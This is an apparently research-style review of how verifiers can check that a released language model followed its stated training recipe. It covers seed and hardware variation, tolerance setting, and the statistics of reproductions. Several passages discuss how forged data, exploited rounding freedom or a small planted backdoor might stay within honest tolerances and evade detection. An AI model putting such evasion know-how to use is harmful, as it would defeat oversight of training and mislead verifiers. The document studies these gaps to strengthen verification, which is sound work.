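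The researchers then trained 25 pronoun systems on each of five BERT models. Seed 0 had an average bias correlation of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference of 0.203 (*p* = 0.009). This *p*-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the researchers had already seen that seed 1 stood out. Five seeds make ten possible pairs, so a cautious correction would multiply the *p*-value by ten, to 0.09. The spread across all 25 seeds still supports the conclusion that bias correlation differs between seeds.

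Both models came from the same procedure. If a developer had released the seed 0 model and the verifier had reproduced only seed 1, this test would have reported a significant difference between two honest runs. The test accounts for randomness in the pronoun systems and the test sentences, but comparing one model with one other does not measure how much BERT models normally differ between runs. A significant difference from a single reproduction is therefore not a reason to reject a release.

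The choice of test set also affects how much honestly trained models appear to differ. On MNLI, pairs of models from different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for pairs that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. On the hardest part of HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat simple shortcuts such as word overlap, agreement was 81.9% for different pretraining seeds and 88.3% for a shared one. Accuracy on these hardest examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. A tolerance set on familiar test data would be much too tight for them.

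### PolyPythias and its outlier runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar resource for models that, like current chatbots and unlike BERT, predict the next token. It extends Pythia, an open family of language models, with nine new runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and fifty runs, each with 154 checkpoints. The seed determines the initial weights and how the software packs documents into training sequences, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

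Average accuracy was generally consistent across models of the same size trained with different seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000 until the end. On questions with four options that the models choose equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

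The paper plots the spread of accuracy at each model size, but its table of variances can't show whether that spread grows or shrinks as models get larger, because the researchers rescaled the scores first. At each size, they rescaled the scores on four tasks so that each task had a standard deviation of one across seeds, then averaged the four scores before computing the variance.

These variances can be used to calculate how strongly scores on the four tasks move together. If the average correlation between the tasks is *ρ*, the variance of their average is (1 + 3*ρ*)/4. The reported variance of 0.58 at 160 million parameters implies a correlation of about 0.44, and the variance of 0.98 at 410 million implies about 0.97. Four benchmarks can therefore provide much less evidence than four independent tests.

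The correlation at 410 million parameters is so high largely because of two bad runs, seeds 3 and 4. Their training loss spiked, and they were the only runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Statistics computed from the weights, such as their norms and variances, departed from the normal pattern long before accuracy fell.

Both outliers are at the largest size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are less stable, because two runs picked at random from the fifty would be the same size 18% of the time.

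Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with loss spikes. Both followed the recipe, so they belong in the null distribution, but including them loosens the tolerance for every release. Excluding them makes the test tighter, but it would then wrongly reject a developer whose own honest run had a loss spike. The verifier should fix the rule for handling outliers before anyone looks at the released model's score.

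Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs of a model with 160 million parameters. Three change only the data order and three only the initial weights, but the paper does not report the two effects separately. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) partly separates them, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds, and substantial variation remained when only the initial weights changed.

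Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern in image classifiers, so a developer who discloses the data order but not the initial weights probably does little to narrow the null distribution.

### Differences between output distributions

Benchmarks record only whether an answer is right. A finer comparison uses the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for models *p* and *q* is:

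KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *s*. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and grows as the probabilities differ more.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured KL divergence between five PolyPythias seeds at each size. The models became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every model was still improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models did not and ended about as far apart as they had started.

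On this measure, larger models have a narrower null distribution, at least between 14 and 410 million parameters. The trend may be understated, because the five seeds at 410 million include one of the outliers. The narrowing was uneven across words. Models agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but on infrequent words they were further apart after training than before it. A verifier who tests for unusual behaviour on rare text would therefore be testing where honestly trained models differ most.

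Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, put these differences on a common scale. They estimated KL divergence, in bits per byte of text, from the probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 texts. To compare seeds, they used seven training runs of a 410-million-parameter model, excluding both outliers.

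| Comparison | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Different seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |

The KL divergence between seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0071. In this method, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so an edit unrelated to the seed noise adds its own divergence to the total. To move the result by two standard deviations, an edit would have to add about 0.014, roughly the change from 1,000 late training steps out of 143,000, so typical fine-tuning would be easy to detect.

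This estimate is optimistic. It is based on seven runs, whose 21 pairs are not independent, and leaves out the two outliers. Its figures for fine-tuning and quantization also come from other models. Still, it suggests that comparing probabilities over many texts gives far more statistical power than comparing a few benchmark scores.

The last row of the table shows that quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, changed the models' probabilities more than a new seed did. A verifier who compared a quantized release with full-precision reproductions could therefore wrongly conclude that the stated training recipe was false.

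### How benchmark spread depends on model size

*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), from a neighbouring field, has the clearest comparison of the same measure at different model sizes. It reports five seeds for each of several BERT models trained on molecules. The 95% interval for the average validation loss narrowed from ± 0.0053 for the smallest model to ± 0.0011 for BERT-Base. With five runs, these intervals correspond to standard deviations between runs of about 0.0043 and 0.0009. The loss also fell by 71%, so the standard deviation only fell from 0.9% to 0.65% of the loss.

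Most papers on ordinary language models measure seed variation at one model size, usually because of cost. *ReScraper* (2026), on cleaning web text for training, measured it at 400 million parameters, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) at 1.6 billion, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) at 3 billion. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set, with ten 7-billion-parameter models that were each trained on 210 billion tokens and differed only in their initial weights.

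| Parameters | Runs | What differed | Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 5 | Seed | Core, a combined score | 15.4 | 0.39 |
| 1.6 billion | 3 | Data in the last 10% of training | Average of ten tasks | 55.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 3 | Seed | Average of several tasks | 54.3 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 10 | Initial weights | HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| 7 billion | 10 | Initial weights | ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 0.87 |
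| 7 billion | 10 | Initial weights | COPA | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The standard deviations in the table depend more on the benchmark than on model size, so they show no trend with size. At 7 billion parameters, they range from 0.12 to 2.04. Much of this range comes from the number of questions, which is 10,042 for HellaSwag and 100 for COPA. The figure at 1.6 billion parameters is too low to represent the variation between full reruns, because all three models shared the first 90% of their training.

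A verifier with only one model can calculate the usual confidence interval for a benchmark score, but it is the wrong basis for the tolerance. It describes how the score might change with a new set of questions, whereas a verifier gives every model the same questions. For HellaSwag, Madaan and colleagues give this interval as ± 0.93 points. Two honest runs would differ by more than about 0.33 points only 5% of the time, so using the interval would make the tolerance nearly three times too loose.

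Madaan and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with a continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. On HellaSwag, the mean was 1,921 times the standard deviation for probability and 608 times for accuracy. But random guessing scores 0.25 on either measure, and the average probability was only 0.283. Subtracting 0.25 from each mean reduces the ratio to about 226 for probability and 391 for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, probability still has the higher ratio after correcting for chance, at 26 compared with 17 for accuracy, so the better choice depends on the benchmark.

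A small spread between seeds is useful only if a false recipe would change the score. *ReScraper*, for example, reports results for five models trained on its own cleaned corpus and five trained on a rival corpus, UltraX. The lowest Core score in the first group was 0.1483, and the highest in the second was 0.1455. If a developer had claimed to use the first corpus but used the second, the released model would have scored below all five honest reproductions.

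### Skills that only some seeds learn

A standard deviation is a poor summary if runs that differ only in seed fall into two separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models learned to handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

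The researchers found the same pattern in larger models from the Qwen2.5 family. Since repeated pretraining would have cost too much, they replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training, using 80 seeds. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When MMLU examples made up 10% of the training data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters were in the higher group.

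*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the ten Pythia seeds at each size and finds that sudden, random gains also occur within full pretraining runs. These gains occur when a model learns the attention patterns a task depends on, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one.

The spread between runs does not necessarily shrink steadily as models get larger. If a share *p* of honest runs learns a skill, and those runs score *g* points higher than the rest, the standard deviation between runs is at least *g*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This lower bound is zero when none or all of the runs learn the skill, and greatest when half do. A tolerance measured on a small model that never learns the skill could therefore be far too tight for a larger model that learns it in half of its runs.

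A few reproductions can also miss one of the groups. If one honest run in five fails to learn a skill, five reproductions have a 33% chance of all learning it. A released model from an honest run that failed to learn the skill would then look like an extreme outlier.

The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues may not have reached such a threshold. They averaged 25.9% on MMLU, barely above guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. When the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They trained only one model of that size, so they could not tell whether models trained with other seeds would jump at the same point. If the timing varies, honest runs that stop near the jump could differ by many times the spread measured on the smaller models.

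## Variation between reruns on different hardware

If the developer publishes the seeds and the data order, faithful reruns differ only because of the hardware and software. Over a full run, these differences grow almost as large as those between runs with different seeds. A verifier who has the developer's saved checkpoints can measure them after a single training step, when they are still tiny.

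### Errors after one training step

Suliman and colleagues made this measurement on four small models. They saved the weights after every step of a training run. They then loaded each checkpoint, trained on the next batch again, and computed the l2 distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. They repeated the procedure ten times and reported the largest distance.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors were no larger than about 10⁻⁶. Raising the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed them by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not have systematically larger errors. Lower precision had a bigger effect. The table gives the largest errors in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16.

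| Model | Task | Parameters | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer | Film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Not reported |
| VGGmini | CIFAR-10 images | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Bfloat16 keeps three fewer binary digits of precision than float16, so its rounding steps are eight times coarser. The errors for LeNet and VGGmini grew by about that factor (7.4 and 8.1), but the fully connected network's error grew 29-fold, so the error depends on more than the format.

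A tolerance based on one of these models would not suit another. In bfloat16, VGGmini's error is about five times the fully connected network's, but VGGmini has 3,600 times as many weights, and its typical error per weight is about a twelfth as large. The learning rate matters too, because in plain gradient descent it multiplies any error in the gradient. Suliman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 throughout, so a verifier checking a run with a higher rate should expect larger errors.

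### A tolerance calibrated on the wrong GPU

The researchers also repeated LeNet's training steps on a different type of GPU from the one that produced the checkpoints, using an RTX 4090 (a recent consumer card) and a Tesla V100 (an older data-centre card). The table gives the order of magnitude of the largest error in 32-bit arithmetic with batches of 100.

| Training and checking hardware | Ordinary routines | Deterministic routines |
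|---|---|---|
| Same type of GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| One RTX 4090 and one V100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The deterministic routines removed the error on matching hardware but made it about ten times larger across the two types of card. Suliman and colleagues don't offer a cause, since much of NVIDIA's software is closed. A developer who switched them on to help verifiers would, in this experiment, have made the check harder for anyone with the other card.

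In their example, a verifier repeats some training steps on an RTX 4090, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸, and adopts that as the tolerance. An honest developer trained on a V100, so the verifier's error on the developer's checkpoints can reach 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the tolerance, and the verifier rejects the run.

The example takes its tolerance from the column for ordinary routines and its error from the column for deterministic ones, but the verifier would make the same mistake using either column alone. With ordinary routines, the error would be 10⁻⁷ against a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. With deterministic routines, the verifier would have measured no error on the RTX 4090 and might have set the tolerance to zero.

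More repeats on the RTX 4090 would not have helped. If both machines are fully deterministic, the error for a given step and pair of GPUs is constant, so repeats on one card all give the same number and no information about the other card.

### The worst admissible pair

The verifier can treat a seed as a random draw, but nobody draws the developer's GPU at random. It is a fixed condition that the verifier may not know. Each combination of a developer's GPU *d* and a verifier's GPU *v* has its own null distribution. Let *q*(*d*, *v*) be the 95th percentile of that distribution. To reject at most 5% of honest releases whatever GPU the developer used, the verifier needs the tolerance:

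*τ*(*v*) = max *q*(*d*, *v*), over all admissible *d*

The admissible GPUs are those the verifier has agreed in advance to allow for. Pooling the measurements from all of them and taking the 95th percentile of the pool does not give the same protection. Suppose a verifier pools equal numbers of honest errors from ten GPU types, and one type always produces larger errors than the rest. That type supplies 10% of the pool and all of the 5% that the verifier rejects, so half of the honest developers who used it fail the test.

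Setting the tolerance at the maximum protects every honest developer, but it also lets a forger deviate further. In the LeNet example with ordinary routines, it raises the tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ even for developers who used the same card as the verifier.

*EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifiable inference (running a finished model), requires a single GPU architecture to avoid this. A verifier of training could instead ask the developer to name the GPU it used, and apply the tolerance for that GPU and the verifier's own. A dishonest developer would have a reason to name whichever GPU has the loosest tolerance, so the declaration should come before training or have independent support.

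A verifier who owns several types of GPU can also repeat each step on all of them and keep the smallest error. If the verifier has an RTX 4090 and a V100, the results of an honest developer who used either card would match one of the reruns to about 10⁻⁸. The tolerance could then stay at 10⁻⁸ without the developer declaring which card they used, but the verifier would have to do the computation twice. With deterministic routines, the tolerance could be zero.

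"Hardware" here must include more than the type of chip. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites tests of a 7-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 in which changing the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Those tests concerned inference, but large training runs also split their sums across many GPUs, a source of variation that the single-GPU experiments on LeNet did not sample.

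The same seed can also produce different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's generator gave inconsistent results for long inputs even with a fixed seed, and wrote their own version of dropout to avoid the problem. If dropout switches off different parts of the network on two machines, their results differ by far more than rounding error, and a tolerance wide enough to cover that would be of little use. The verifier should check that the random numbers match before measuring anything else.

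### Measuring tolerances across devices with TAO

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the maximum over hardware pairs to much larger models, but to check inference rather than training. It compares both parties' outputs for each operator (one elementary step, such as a matrix multiplication) when they start from the same inputs, so errors from earlier operators don't build up in the comparison.

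They set the tolerances as follows:

1. Run the model on 50 inputs on each of four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100), and record every operator's output.
2. For each operator, input and pair of GPUs, compute the absolute and relative differences between the two outputs, number by number.
3. Find the percentiles of those differences, from the 1st to the 100th.
4. For each percentile, keep the largest value over all inputs and all pairs of GPUs.
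5. Multiply the result by three as a safety margin.

A new result fails at an operator if its differences exceed the tolerance at any percentile. Checking many percentiles restricts the whole distribution of differences, so a dishonest provider can't shift every number in the output by the largest amount seen in honest runs.

Yao and colleagues checked whether 50 inputs were enough by tracking each operator's estimates as they added inputs and by removing inputs one at a time. For nine operators in ten, the measures of drift and single-input influence in the final estimates were at most 5%, while a measure of recent fluctuation reached 11%.

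These checks support the tolerances less than they seem to. They track the running median over inputs, but the tolerance uses the maximum. A median can settle after a few dozen inputs while the maximum continues to rise. The published checks also cover only the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles of the differences, not the largest ones. The tolerances therefore rely more on the safety factor of three than on the stability results.

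The system raised no false disputes on 1,000 honest inputs per model, with or without the safety factor. If the inputs are independent, each model's false-reject rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the hardware tested, which may not have included the worst pair. Without the safety factor, a new input on the worst pair has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the maximum of 50 earlier ones, if there are no ties. The chance that none of 1,000 new inputs exceeds it is 50/1,050, or about 5%, even if only one percentile is checked. Zero disputes on all three models would therefore be unlikely on the worst pair, so the honest runs probably used pairs with smaller differences.

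The researchers also attacked their own system by searching for small changes to the operators' outputs that would stay within the tolerances but change the model's answer. None of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded, even with the tolerances tripled. This is good evidence that this kind of attack doesn't work on inference, but it doesn't show how far an attacker could move a model's weights over thousands of training steps.

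#### Theoretical rounding bounds

*TAO* also uses limits derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of *n* numbers *xᵢ*, added one after another, the rounding error is at most:

γ × Σ|*xᵢ*|, where γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

Here *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but reaching this worst case requires every rounding error to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and with probability at least 99.93% the factor is no more than about 4*u*√*n*. For 4,096 numbers this is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, one-sixteenth of γ.

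These bounds hold for any device that follows the assumed arithmetic, including devices the verifier has never tested. But they are very loose. In the two language models that Yao and colleagues examined, the bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences. Attacks that stayed within the probabilistic bounds changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in up to 2.4% of attempts. With the worst-case bounds, attacks on BERT succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts for the easiest targets.

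The assumptions may also fail on the hardware that trains large models. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) found in *Hawkeye* that Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply matrices, cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. This always moves a number towards zero, so in a sum of positive numbers the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the smaller bound no longer applies. Yao and colleagues avoided the faster, less precise modes and ran everything in 32-bit arithmetic.

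Yao and colleagues measured tolerances only for the devices in their sample. They acknowledge that a new GPU or software library may produce honest results outside these tolerances, and they suggest approving hardware configurations in advance and updating the tolerances when a new configuration appears. They also outline an extension to training, in which the two parties find the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operator within it, but they did not test it. Because the weights change at every training step, a verifier would probably need to repeat the measurements at several stages of the run.

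### Logging rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the variation instead of measuring it. The developer trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually erases them. The differences survive when two GPUs' results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

For example, if results are rounded to whole numbers, 2.499 on the developer's GPU becomes 2 while 2.501 on the verifier's becomes 3, and the two runs diverge. To prevent this, the developer records in a log that it rounded down, and the verifier follows the log and rounds 2.501 down to 2 as well.

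The verifier must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the developer has 2.001 and the verifier has 1.999, the developer rounds down to 2 and the verifier rounds up to 2. Copying "down" would give the verifier 1. The developer therefore records a direction only when the value is far enough from a representable number, and otherwise records "ignore".

With this log, the verifier reproduced the developer's weights exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types tested. This held for both a ResNet-50 image classifier trained from scratch and a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model with 117 million parameters. The tolerance can then be zero even though the hardware differs.

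The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the verifier's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, in software that the researchers had not optimized. Storage was the main limitation. After compression, the log took 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The complete log for 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training, or about 78,000 steps, would occupy about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 MB.

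Almost none of the log is useful. For ResNet-50, the verifier had to correct about 25 of roughly 456 million rounding decisions per step. Coarser rounding reduced that number, and the researchers observed no corrections at the coarsest settings. Discarding the log would still be risky, because training can magnify one missed correction into a completely different set of weights.

The log also gives the developer some freedom, because a developer who knows the verifier's GPU can find the values that lie close to a rounding boundary and choose which way to round them. With *n* such values there are 2ⁿ possible models, all of which pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too limited for the developer to plant a chosen backdoor, because the developer must still use the agreed data and settings. They also found that hardware differences changed the model much less than a different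 data order did. They leave open what a determined attacker could achieve by choosing among these models.

Badash and colleagues' method would need no log. They worked out how Tensor Cores add numbers and wrote a simulator that gives the same results on an ordinary processor. On NVIDIA's Ampere chips, for example, a Tensor Core adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while on the newer Hopper chips it adds all sixteen at once. The simulator matched the hardware exactly on 100,000 random matrix products.

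A verifier could use it to imitate the developer's GPU without owning one, or to try each supported type in turn if the developer had not named the GPU. So far it covers only matrix multiplication on some NVIDIA chips. The researchers have not yet built it into a complete model, and other operations such as attention still need the same analysis.

### Zero error or a tolerance

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier should accept any error. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argue that training is deterministic once the seeds, software and hardware are fixed, so any error is a sign of foul play. Baluta and colleagues also prove that existing methods of swapping training batches cannot produce exactly the same weights, so a verifier who demands zero error would catch every forgery made this way.

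Suliman and colleagues consider exact reproduction unrealistic without the original hardware, so they would accept errors as large as those in honest reruns. The safety of this tolerance depends on the numerical precision and on how much of the data is forged. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, but only about 100 times in bfloat16. When they replaced one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the honest noise. Small changes to the data in low-precision training are therefore the hardest to detect with a tolerance, and raising it to allow for an unknown GPU makes them even harder to detect.

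In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a check that tolerates small differences could miss one. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown that "small enough" differences stay harmless when an attacker chooses them. Yao and colleagues defend tolerances, arguing that users rarely need identical bits and that exact repetition means giving up fast, well-tested software. Their argument is stronger for inference, where a tiny difference rarely changes the answer, than for training, where it can grow at every step.

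How hard it is to repeat a training run exactly depends heavily on whether the hardware can vary. On one type of GPU, the slowdown is moderate. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that routines with a fixed order of addition lose about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a slowdown of up to 37.9% for the backward pass of attention, the part of training that computes its gradients. At least one leading developer has accepted such slowdowns, since DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. Lack of access to matching hardware is now a stronger objection to zero tolerance than the slowdown from determinism.

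Exact repetition across different hardware takes much more work. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step and get identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors. Their software adds the numbers in each sum in a fixed order and derives each random number directly from the seed and that number's position. It also limits every device to what the least capable one supports. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes all the other devices do the same.

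Donaghy and colleagues report that their method takes about five times as long as optimized PyTorch. This excludes the time spent computing a fingerprint of the weights after every step, which the published record needs. With fingerprinting included, training was 6.7 times slower than with PyTorch, as their 48 GPUs processed 169,400 tokens per second instead of 1,136,000. Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days and would have taken about four with PyTorch. They also used 8-bit arithmetic in much of the model to save time, and the final training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

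In return, the verifier no longer has to know which GPU the developer used. However, the verifier does have to trust the shared software. Gensyn describes its library of operations as proprietary, and an error in it would affect the original run and the rerun in the same way, so the two would still match.

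## Setting a tolerance from a limited number of reproductions

A verifier can run only a few reproductions, so they see only a small sample of the null distribution. The number of reproductions limits how low a false-reject rate they can guarantee.

### The rank rule

Suppose a verifier trains *n* reproductions, computes one value for each, such as the held-out loss, and sets the tolerance at the largest. The verifier rejects the released model if its value exceeds the tolerance. If the released weights came from the recipe, the *n* + 1 runs are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the largest value. The false-reject rate is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties, whatever the shape of the null distribution.

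The same argument gives a *p*-value for any position in the ranking:

*p* = (1 + number of reproductions with a value at least as large as the released model's) / (*n* + 1)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that if the runs are exchangeable, the *p*-value is at most *α* with probability no greater than *α*, whatever the test statistic. A poor statistic reduces the test's power but doesn't raise the false-reject rate above *α*.

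The 1 in the numerator counts the released model itself. Without it, a release beyond all the reproductions would get *p* = 0, which would wrongly imply that an honest run could never produce such a result.

With *n* reproductions, the *p*-value can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so ten reproductions can't support a false-reject rate below 9.1%, however unusual the released model looks. A 5% rate requires at least 19 reproductions, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. These figures are for a one-sided test. If the verifier would also reject a suspiciously low value, the minimum rate doubles to 2/(*n* + 1), and a 5% rate requires at least 39 reproductions.

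The available rates are also coarse: with 25 reproductions, the verifier can choose 3.8% or 7.7%, but nothing in between. Ties, which are common on small benchmarks such as the 100-question COPA, lower the rate further if the verifier rejects only releases strictly above every reproduction.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The test shuffles the hidden units of one model *T* times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the second model. Every order of the units is equally likely at random initialization, and ordinary training treats all units alike, so if the models are independent, the original is exchangeable with its shuffled copies. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*T* + 1), and *T* can be large because shuffling requires no training. Across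 210 pairs of models, the method identified all 69 related pairs.

A verifier could use this method to find out whether a model supposedly trained from scratch is a fine-tuned copy of another. But it can't replace reproductions in a test of the recipe, because the shuffled copies all compute the same function and so don't show how a second training run would turn out.

### Average false-reject rate and guaranteed false-reject rate

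The false-reject rate of 1/(*n* + 1) is an average over all the sets of reproductions a verifier might have drawn. Once the verifier has trained a particular set and chosen the tolerance, the true rate is fixed but unknown. If the reproductions happen to lie close together, the tolerance is too tight and the true rate is higher than the average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a large excess of this kind a bad calibration event.

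The probability of such bad luck is easy to calculate when the reproductions are independent. Let *a* be the highest false-reject rate the verifier will accept. The true rate exceeds *a* only when all *n* reproductions fall in the lowest 1 − *a* of the null distribution, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With 19 reproductions, the true rate averages 5%, but it has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

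A more cautious verifier can demand 95% confidence that the true rate is at most *a*. The number of runs then has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For *a* = 5% the solution is 58.4, so the verifier needs 59 runs. For *a* = 1% it is 298.1, so they need 299. Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same two numbers. The table compares the two guarantees when the tolerance is the largest value among the reproductions.

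| Reproductions | Average false-reject rate | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For a single release, the average false-reject rate is usually the right figure, because it is the probability of a false reject before anyone has trained a reproduction. The upper limit matters more when a verifier uses the same tolerance many times, because a tolerance that is too tight by chance will keep causing false rejects.

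Even for a small model, the run counts in the lower rows are hard to reach. Each BERT run by Sellam and colleagues took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Done one after another on 16 chips, 25 runs would take nearly four months and 299 would take 3.7 years.

*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), on computer simulations of nuclear plants, reports a check of the 59-run figure using 1,000 simulated samples of that size. The largest value was above the true 95th percentile in about 940 samples, within the 938 to 964 that theory predicts. The paper still criticises the method because later runs can exceed the limit. That objection is serious if one run over the limit means a damaged reactor, but less so for a verifier who has agreed to reject up to 5% of honest releases and so already accepts that some may exceed it.

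Both guarantees can be adapted to limits set at other ranks. According to *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026), the share of the distribution inside the limits follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *k*, *k*) distribution, where *k* depends on the ranks used. The value of *k* is 1 when the only limit is the largest reproduction, and 2 when the limits are the smallest and largest reproductions or when the only limit is the second largest. With *k* = 2, a verifier needs 93 reproductions for 95% confidence that the false-reject rate is at most 5%.

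Using the second-largest value makes the tolerance less dependent on a single extreme run, but a verifier with 59 to 92 runs must use the largest value to keep the guarantee. Each additional run in that range can only raise the largest value or leave it unchanged, so extra training tends to loosen the tolerance. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this coarseness a major limitation of Wilks' method because it makes the limits more extreme than necessary.

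The guarantee on the average rate requires only exchangeability, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the high-confidence guarantee requires independent runs from the same distribution. This difference matters when the test statistic is a distance between models.

### Prediction intervals under a normal distribution

A verifier who can't afford 19 runs may prefer to assume that the statistic is normally distributed. The tolerance then comes from the reproductions' mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, and two similar formulas are easy to confuse:

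- The confidence interval for the mean is *x̄* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*.
- The prediction interval for one new run is *x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

*t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and is about 2.06 for a 95% interval with 25 runs. Luko and Brown, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, explain that a confidence interval is for an unknown parameter such as a mean, while a prediction interval is for future observations. An honest release is one more observation, so the verifier needs the prediction interval. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new run's variation, and the 1/*n* accounts for the uncertainty in *x̄*.

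The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained had a mean HellaSwag score of 70.1, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 70.1 ± 0.09, and the prediction interval for an eleventh run is 70.1 ± 0.28. If a verifier used the confidence interval as the tolerance, about half of honest releases would fail. With 100 runs, about 84% would fail, compared with 70% for the 25 BERT models.

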